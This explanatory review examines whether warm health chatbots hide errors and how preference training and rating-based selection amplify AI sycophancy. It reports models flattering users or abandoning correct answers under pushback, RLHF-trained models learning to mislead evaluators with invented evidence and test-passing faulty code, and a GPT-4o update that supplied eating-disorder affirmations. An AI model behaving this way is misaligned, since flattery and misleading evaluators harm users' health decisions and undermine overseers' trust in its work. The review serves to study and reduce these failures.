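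*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* compared chatbot and physician replies to patients on an online forum. People rated the chatbot's replies as more empathetic and trusted them more. Those replies contained more validation, praise for seeking help and non-judgmental language, but also more medical information and a clearer structure. Any of these could make an answer seem more trustworthy, so the study can't show that warmth was the reason.

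In a second experiment, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people saw correct and incorrect chatbot answers about gardening, maths and medicine, and rated whether each contained enough information to judge its accuracy. Correct answers averaged 3.45 and incorrect ones 3.38, a gap of about 0.06 standard deviations, so people couldn't tell from the text which answers were accurate. They did care about accuracy. Their trust fell by 1.42 points when they learned an answer was wrong and rose by only 0.45 when they learned it was right.

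A tentative tone doesn't seem to warn people either. In *But it sounded confident*, participants rated chatbots' medical advice as confident whether it sounded sure or unsure, including a reply that said a symptom was "probably just eye strain or dehydration". They were more careful about acting on the advice, and in some scenarios, such as a child with a high fever, they were significantly less willing to follow it than their confidence ratings would suggest. Ratings of tone can therefore overstate the danger, because some people who find a chatbot authoritative will still call a doctor.

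### Does warmth itself hide the errors?

None of these experiments varied warmth alone. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) came closest, though it used trivia questions instead of health advice. The researchers gave 199 people six difficult questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers wrote neutral answers, then had a warm chatbot rewrite them with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!" Each person saw only one style and could search the web.

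The odds that people agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high when the chatbot was warm (p = 0.030). For example, if 40% of people would accept a wrong answer in the neutral style, about 58% would accept it in the warm one. There was no sign that warmth made people less likely to look things up. Whether people checked was mostly a matter of habit, since 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did.

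People also agreed more with the warm chatbot when it was right, and by nearly the same amount (odds 1.9 times as high, p = 0.057). Warmth may have made them more willing to accept any answer, without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their accuracy on the questions that the chatbot got wrong wasn't significantly lower with the warm version. Agreement with wrong answers can rise without accuracy falling, because each question had four options and someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one. The analysis also adjusted for how confident people felt and how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. People reported both after seeing the chatbot's answer, so the warm style could have influenced these ratings, and adjusting for them may have distorted the result.

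In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025) found a much larger difference. They showed 61 community health workers in rural India mock-ups of WhatsApp chats with four bots. Each bot gave the same advice in a different voice, and about half of the advice was wrong. The workers said whether they would follow the advice. The table combines routine and difficult questions, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

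| Voice | Would follow correct advice | Would follow wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Stories from a fellow health worker | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) |
| What most local health workers do | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| Neutral | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) |
| Official health department | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The workers accepted correct advice at similar rates from all four bots, but they accepted nearly all the wrong advice from the friendly one and almost none from the official one. One worker said the official style made her slow down and compare the answer with what she knew. Another was unsure about a false statement that children who miss a measles-rubella vaccine at nine months shouldn't have it later, but she accepted it after the bot said another worker at her health centre had given the same advice.

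That worker's reason shows why the result doesn't isolate the effect of warmth. The friendly bot was warmer, but it also offered a colleague's experience as evidence. The wrong answers also differed in how easy they were to check. These workers had trained on government guidelines, so they could recognise a false claim about what the health department recommends. A claim that a colleague had stopped counselling a reluctant family could well be true, even though following her example would be a mistake. The numbers are also small, and each worker judged only four answers.

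People may forgive a friendly chatbot after they learn that it was wrong. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, Sen and Lee (2026) had 120 people chat with Drew, a sociable chatbot that made a false claim about nutrition or sleep, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. A web page, an expert chatbot or Drew itself later corrected the claim. All three corrections worked equally well, but people who heard the correction from Drew rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in the other two groups. Everyone chatted with the same friendly Drew, so the study can't show whether a colder chatbot would have lost more trust.

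No study here isolates how warmth affects whether people notice wrong health advice. Such a study would need right and wrong answers to health questions, each in a warm and a neutral version with the same facts. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI*, point out the same gap in research on tools for clinicians. They discuss an experiment in which people found an emotion-sensing system more reliable than a basic one, although both used the same prediction model. The experiment didn't test whether users of the emotion-sensing system were better or worse at spotting its errors.

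### Warmth doesn't always win trust

People don't always trust a warm chatbot more, although the worry about hidden errors assumes that they do. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* cites experiments in which empathetic wording made medical chatbots seem warmer, which made people trust them more and want to use them more. But in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes*, five days of friendly conversation with an AI raised people's ratings of its empathy (67.8, against 51.6 after keeping a journal) and left their trust in AI chatbots almost unchanged (3.30 against 3.25).

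Averages like these can hide opposite reactions. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, a survey of people caring for children with infections, warmth affected caregivers' satisfaction, but 18 caregivers rejected any empathetic language from an AI. They found it performative or manipulative, and it made the chatbot less credible to them. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), some people trusted AI more because its tone was objective, while others trusted it less because it lacked empathy. A warm tone might make errors easier to notice for people who distrust sympathy from a machine.

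### The case for a kind tone

A kind tone can also help people ask questions they would otherwise keep to themselves. The Indian health workers chose the friendly bot in 53 of its 61 comparisons with the other bots. One said she could ask it openly about vaginal discharge, menstruation or family planning, but would feel judged asking a doctor or the official bot. Another had stopped asking about her mistakes after a supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues.

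Persuasive chatbots can also be accurate. The clinician who checked 50 evidence-based statements from the HPV chatbots found no errors, and clinicians found none in a sample of the AI's messages from the colorectal trial. Both trials used specific instructions on a well-documented subject, and the colorectal pamphlets drew on an expert text.

These checks are reassuring about frequent errors but less informative about rare ones. If one statement in 20 were wrong, a random sample of 50 would still contain no errors about 8% of the time. Checking individual statements also won't reveal what a message leaves out, because every sentence in a one-sided message can be true. The colorectal pamphlets, for example, favoured stool tests.

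Whether warmth does more good than harm depends on how accurate the chatbot is. In an invented example, a neutral chatbot gives 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 2% are wrong. People follow 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice. A warm version makes people follow both kinds more often, by 10 percentage points each. The last row adds the 8.6-point rise in errors that Ibrahim and colleagues found on medical questions.

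| Chatbot | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, 2% wrong | 784 | 8 |
| Warm, 2% wrong | 882 | 10 |
| Warm, 10.6% wrong | 805 | 53 |

If the warm chatbot is as accurate as the neutral one, people follow 98 more pieces of good advice and only two more pieces of bad advice. This is probably worthwhile unless the bad advice is dangerous. If warmth also makes the chatbot less accurate, people follow only 21 more pieces of good advice and 45 more pieces of bad advice. A health agency would have to check the warm version's accuracy, because checking the neutral version wouldn't reveal the loss.

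### Why true and false messages can get the same ratings

Users' empathy ratings wouldn't reveal wrong health advice. *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), an Australian survey, found a large difference in how empathetic people thought two summaries of health information were. Their explanations were mostly about tone, narrative voice and word choice, and much less about clinical content. If empathy ratings depend on wording, a summary could get the same rating even if its facts were changed.

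Suppose a mother asks two chatbots whether the HPV vaccine is worth it for her daughter. Both begin by calling it a thoughtful question that many parents have. The first says the vaccine prevents about 90% of the cancers that HPV causes. The second says it prevents all of them, so her daughter will never need cervical screening. The second answer is false, and it could lead the daughter to skip screening she will still need.

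The mother has no reason to rate the second chatbot lower. It was just as kind, addressed her question just as directly, and gave a simpler, more comforting answer. She could mark it down for accuracy only if she already knew the right answer, and she probably asked because she didn't. None of the single-question ratings in the HPV trial covered whether the information was true.

Measuring persuasion wouldn't reveal the false answer either. Both chatbots encourage the mother to vaccinate her daughter, and the one that promises complete protection might raise her intention score more. Vaccination records would also make that chatbot look successful, because the harm would come years later, when the daughter ignored an invitation to be screened. To find the error, someone would have to compare the chatbot's statements with the medical evidence.

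## What happens when chatbots are chosen or trained by users' ratings?

A mother's high rating for a comforting but false answer does little harm by itself, but it matters more when someone uses ratings like hers to choose the chatbot other parents will talk to. A health agency does this when it tries several chatbots and buys the one users liked best, and a developer does it when training a model to give more of the answers people prefer. Both processes favour whatever raises ratings, whether or not it helps users.

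### How preference training works

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then to imitate example conversations. Preference training usually comes next. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question.
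2. A person chooses the one they prefer.
3. Developers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. If two answers have equal scores, the prediction is that half of people would choose each. If one is a point ahead, the prediction is that 73% would choose it.
4. Developers adjust the original model so that it writes high-scoring answers more often, while limiting how far it moves from where it started.

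None of these steps requires anyone to check an answer against medical evidence. For example, a parent might write that she is glad her vaccinated daughter will never need cervical screening. The chatbot could mistakenly share her relief or correctly tell her that her daughter will still need screening.

Suppose raters like reassurance and often can't spot errors. Between two equally accurate answers, 73% choose the more reassuring one, so a reassuring tone adds 1 point to an answer's reward. Between two equally reassuring answers, only 60% choose the accurate one, so accuracy adds 0.4 points. A reassuring but wrong answer then scores 1, an accurate but less reassuring one scores 0.4, and the reward model predicts that 65% of raters would prefer the wrong answer.

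In an idealized version of step 4, training multiplies each answer's original share by e^(β × reward), then rescales the shares to total 100%. The number β measures how hard the developer pushes for reward. If the model originally gave the wrong reply 20% of the time, the shares change as follows.

| Training pressure (β) | Reassuring but wrong | Plain and right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no preference training) | 20% | 80% |
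| 1 | 31% | 69% |
| 2 | 45% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 27% |

The raters in this example value accuracy but reward it less than tone. Their preference is mild, but training on it greatly changes what the model writes.

A reply that was both reassuring and true would score 1.4 and beat both of the others. Tone and accuracy conflict most when the parent finds the false belief itself reassuring. Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy, does the most damage in these cases. The effect also depends on how often the model gave the wrong reply to begin with. If it had started out doing so only 1% of the time, a pressure of 2 would have raised that to about 3%.

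Shapira and colleagues prove that preference training increases sycophancy when answers that agree with the user are over-represented among the model's high-reward answers. In their experiments, rewards often favoured agreement, and the models' behaviour shifted in every set-up they tried. They also show that a system can become more sycophantic without any training if it writes several answers and sends only the one with the highest reward. An agency that picks the best-liked chatbot from a shortlist is making a similar selection, but among chatbots instead of answers.

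### Do people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans on advice about personal conflicts. In two, people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticized that person. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot.

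Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted them more, and were about 13% more inclined to use the same source again. But after the live chats, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt about 1 point more in the right about the conflict, on a 7-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had seen sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

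One of the experiments also varied tone. A friendly, human-like style made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, although the chatbot's agreement did change their judgement. A health agency therefore needs to check what a chatbot agrees with, as well as how kind it sounds.

The size of the preference for sycophancy is harder to judge, because the experiments had no neutral chatbot. In a preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) told one live chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would rate a chatbot lower if it had decided against them in advance, even if they did not want flattery. No one established who was at fault in the conflicts discussed with the live chatbots, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been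 correct.

Naveed and Fain (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. One told it to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful, one made it mildly sycophantic, one made it strongly sycophantic, and one left its usual manner unchanged. They measured accuracy by having a simulated user repeatedly argue for a wrong answer. They collected ratings separately from 200 people who discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week.

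| Version | Correct after pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

On neutral questions, where nobody argued back, all four versions were about equally accurate. Yet the version that best withstood pressure got the lowest ratings from users. It averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and scored lower for respect and trust. A second group of 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ detectably between versions.

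However, the ratings did not keep rising with sycophancy, and neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments and donations, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Users rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable, but by less than a tenth of a point on each measure.

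These results are compatible if people rate a chatbot lower for contradicting them but don't rate it higher for more flattery than they are used to. In that case, choosing by ratings wouldn't produce ever more flattering chatbots, but it would still count against one that corrected its users. Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it. If they disliked the wording, a developer could change that without making the chatbot less accurate.

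### Training that made errors more convincing

Ratings can also reward a model for hiding its mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two small models that are now old. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answer, and the other wrote computer programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and were paid more for correct judgments.

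| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong work accepted before training | Wrong work accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, people's general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, people's judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but accuracy barely improved. The trained reading model backed its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more plausible invented evidence. The programming reward was based on a few simple tests, like those the evaluators tended to run, rather than on ratings. The trained model's faulty programs often passed the tests that evaluators wrote.

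Three minutes is too short to read a passage of several thousand words carefully, so better-resourced evaluators would have caught more errors. But these evaluators had the passage in front of them and a financial reason to find the mistake. Users of a health chatbot, such as a parent rating an answer about vaccine safety, usually have neither, so they are probably in a weaker position to catch errors.

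### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI's fullest explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes several changes in the update, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

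Before the release, the model did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off but didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, which OpenAI had no specific test for. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The flattery extended to health. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger pangs and dizziness, which it supplied. Someone who really wanted those affirmations would presumably have given the answer a thumbs-up.

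OpenAI's account doesn't prove that the thumbs ratings caused the problem, because it was an early assessment and the company had simultaneously changed how the model used memory and recent data. But the episode does show that favourable user tests can miss a fault serious enough for a developer to withdraw a product. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

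### Are ratings the main cause of sycophancy?

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that sycophancy comes mostly from the training done before preference training. They tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. By the end of training on example conversations, the models had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training.

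This fits the warm-training study by Ibrahim and colleagues, in which training on example replies, without ratings, made models less accurate. It also fits the mathematical analysis by Shapira and colleagues, in which preference training can reduce sycophancy if the reward favours correction. But the three open models weren't trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from millions of ChatGPT users, so the results can't rule out OpenAI's explanation. A developer that improves the ratings it uses for training would still need to check its example conversations.

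In one test, the researchers argued against a model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, adding a citation in the last round. The three finished models switched to a wrong answer between 43% and 68% of the time. A parent who has read a persuasive article against vaccination could unintentionally put the same pressure on a chatbot.

### What laboratories have changed since 2025

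After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to expert testers, and block a launch over bad behaviour even if users liked the model. The GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's safety tests, listed lower sycophancy among its main advances. By GPT-5.1, OpenAI was measuring problems such as emotional reliance in live use, as well as testing the model on difficult prepared conversations.

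Anthropic, too, reports less sycophancy in its newer models. According to *Anthropic sycophancy reduction metrics for Claude 4.5 model family* (2026), Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower than the earlier Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of users' delusions. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* describes a later study of people asking Claude for guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations without pushback from the user and 18% of those with it. Anthropic then wrote training examples aimed at the problem, and the rate in relationship advice halved in its Opus 4.7 model.

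Independent measurements from 2026 are less encouraging. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more arguments for what the user was already inclined to do than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. The laboratories may still have made progress on the worst cases, since a model can stop encouraging delusions and still give a user who wants to buy a particular share more reasons for buying it than against.

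The same experiment gives some reason not to overstate the harm. Although the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, it also gave people useful information and improved their accuracy on questions with a right answer by 0.12 standard deviations. People who initially leaned in opposite directions made more similar decisions after using it, but this effect almost disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot.

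That last result should concern health agencies, because a hesitant parent starts out leaning against the vaccine, and a chatbot that mostly supports her existing view is less likely to change it. The tasks weren't about vaccination, however, and the HPV chatbots were instructed to persuade, which would have limited how much they could agree with parents. Still, an agency that kept revising such a chatbot to please hesitant parents could gradually undo the effect of those instructions.

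### What would an agency get wrong?

Suppose an agency is choosing among ten chatbots whose true effects on intention have a standard deviation of 3 points out of 100. If satisfaction and effect both follow a bell curve, the best-liked chatbot will be about 1.54 standard deviations above average on satisfaction. The gain in persuasion from choosing it depends on the correlation between satisfaction and effect across chatbots. The table uses an assumed correlation of 0.2.

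| How the agency chooses | Expected gain over an average chatbot (points of intention) |
|---|---|
| At random | 0 |
| Highest satisfaction | 0.9 |
| Highest intention in a randomized trial, 300 people per chatbot | 4.2 |
| Perfect knowledge of each chatbot's effect | 4.6 |

The trial row assumes that individual scores scatter by 25 points, as in the earlier examples. The trial would need 3,000 people but would capture most of the possible gain. Choosing by satisfaction would capture about a fifth of it. Even that may be optimistic, since O'Keefe found an average correlation close to zero when ranking messages within studies. If the best-liked chatbots were the ones that agreed with parents' doubts, the correlation could be negative, and the agency would then do better to choose at random.

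Choosing on empathy alone could also lead an agency to buy a chatbot when, as the colorectal trial suggests, a well-written page might do.

Ignoring ratings would also be a mistake, because a chatbot can't help people who won't use it. For example, an agency might offer a chatbot to 10,000 parents. If 15% use a blunt one that raises their intentions by 12 points each, the total gain is 18,000 points. If 30% use a pleasant one that raises intentions by only 8 points each, the total is 24,000, so the pleasant chatbot does more good even though it persuades each user less.

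It isn't clear how well satisfaction predicts use. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues said they were more likely to return to the sycophantic source, but the researchers didn't observe whether they did. In Naveed and Fain's study, people exchanged about as many messages with the low-rated accurate chatbot as with the others, though they were paid to take part. An agency can measure use directly by counting how many people start a conversation, finish it and come back.

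Low ratings also help find faults. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It might be a broken link, a repeated question or a reply that made someone feel judged for not vaccinating. A person can find out which by reading the complaints, but can't tell from an average score whether a chatbot was rude or politely told people they were mistaken.

### Can better ratings solve the problem?

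One reply is that careless ratings are to blame and developers should collect better ones. If doctors rated the answers in the screening example, they might choose the accurate one 82% of the time when both were equally reassuring. Accuracy would then count for 1.5 points and tone for 1. At a pressure of 2, the wrong answer's share would fall from 20% to about 8% instead of rising to 45%.

Some evidence suggests that expert involvement helps. *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Responses that fell short of OpenAI's desired behaviour became 65% to 80% less common. OpenAI set that standard itself, and the figure doesn't show whether the people in distress fared better. Experts can also miss things, as OpenAI's testers did when they sensed a problem with GPT-4o but didn't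 identify it.

Delayed ratings would give people time to find out whether the advice was any good. A parent could rate the chatbot after seeing a nurse, who might have corrected something it said. This would address the problem OpenAI admitted with short-term feedback, but neither OpenAI nor Cheng and colleagues tested it. Many people wouldn't reply, and a delay of weeks would be too short to expose advice that leads someone to skip screening years later.

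Rewarding the outcome itself has more direct support. When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether their work was correct, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. Shapira and colleagues propose instead subtracting just enough reward from answers that agree with the user to stop training from making a model more sycophantic. Both methods are easier to apply to questions with a known answer than to a parent's worries about her child.

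Health outcomes can also become bad targets. A chatbot trained only to raise intentions to vaccinate might learn to promise complete protection from cancer. Adding an accuracy score to the total wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a large enough gain in persuasion could outweigh it, just as tone outweighed accuracy in the screening example. It would be safer for the agency to first have clinicians reject any chatbot that makes dangerous errors, including when users push back, and then compare the rest on intentions, use and satisfaction.
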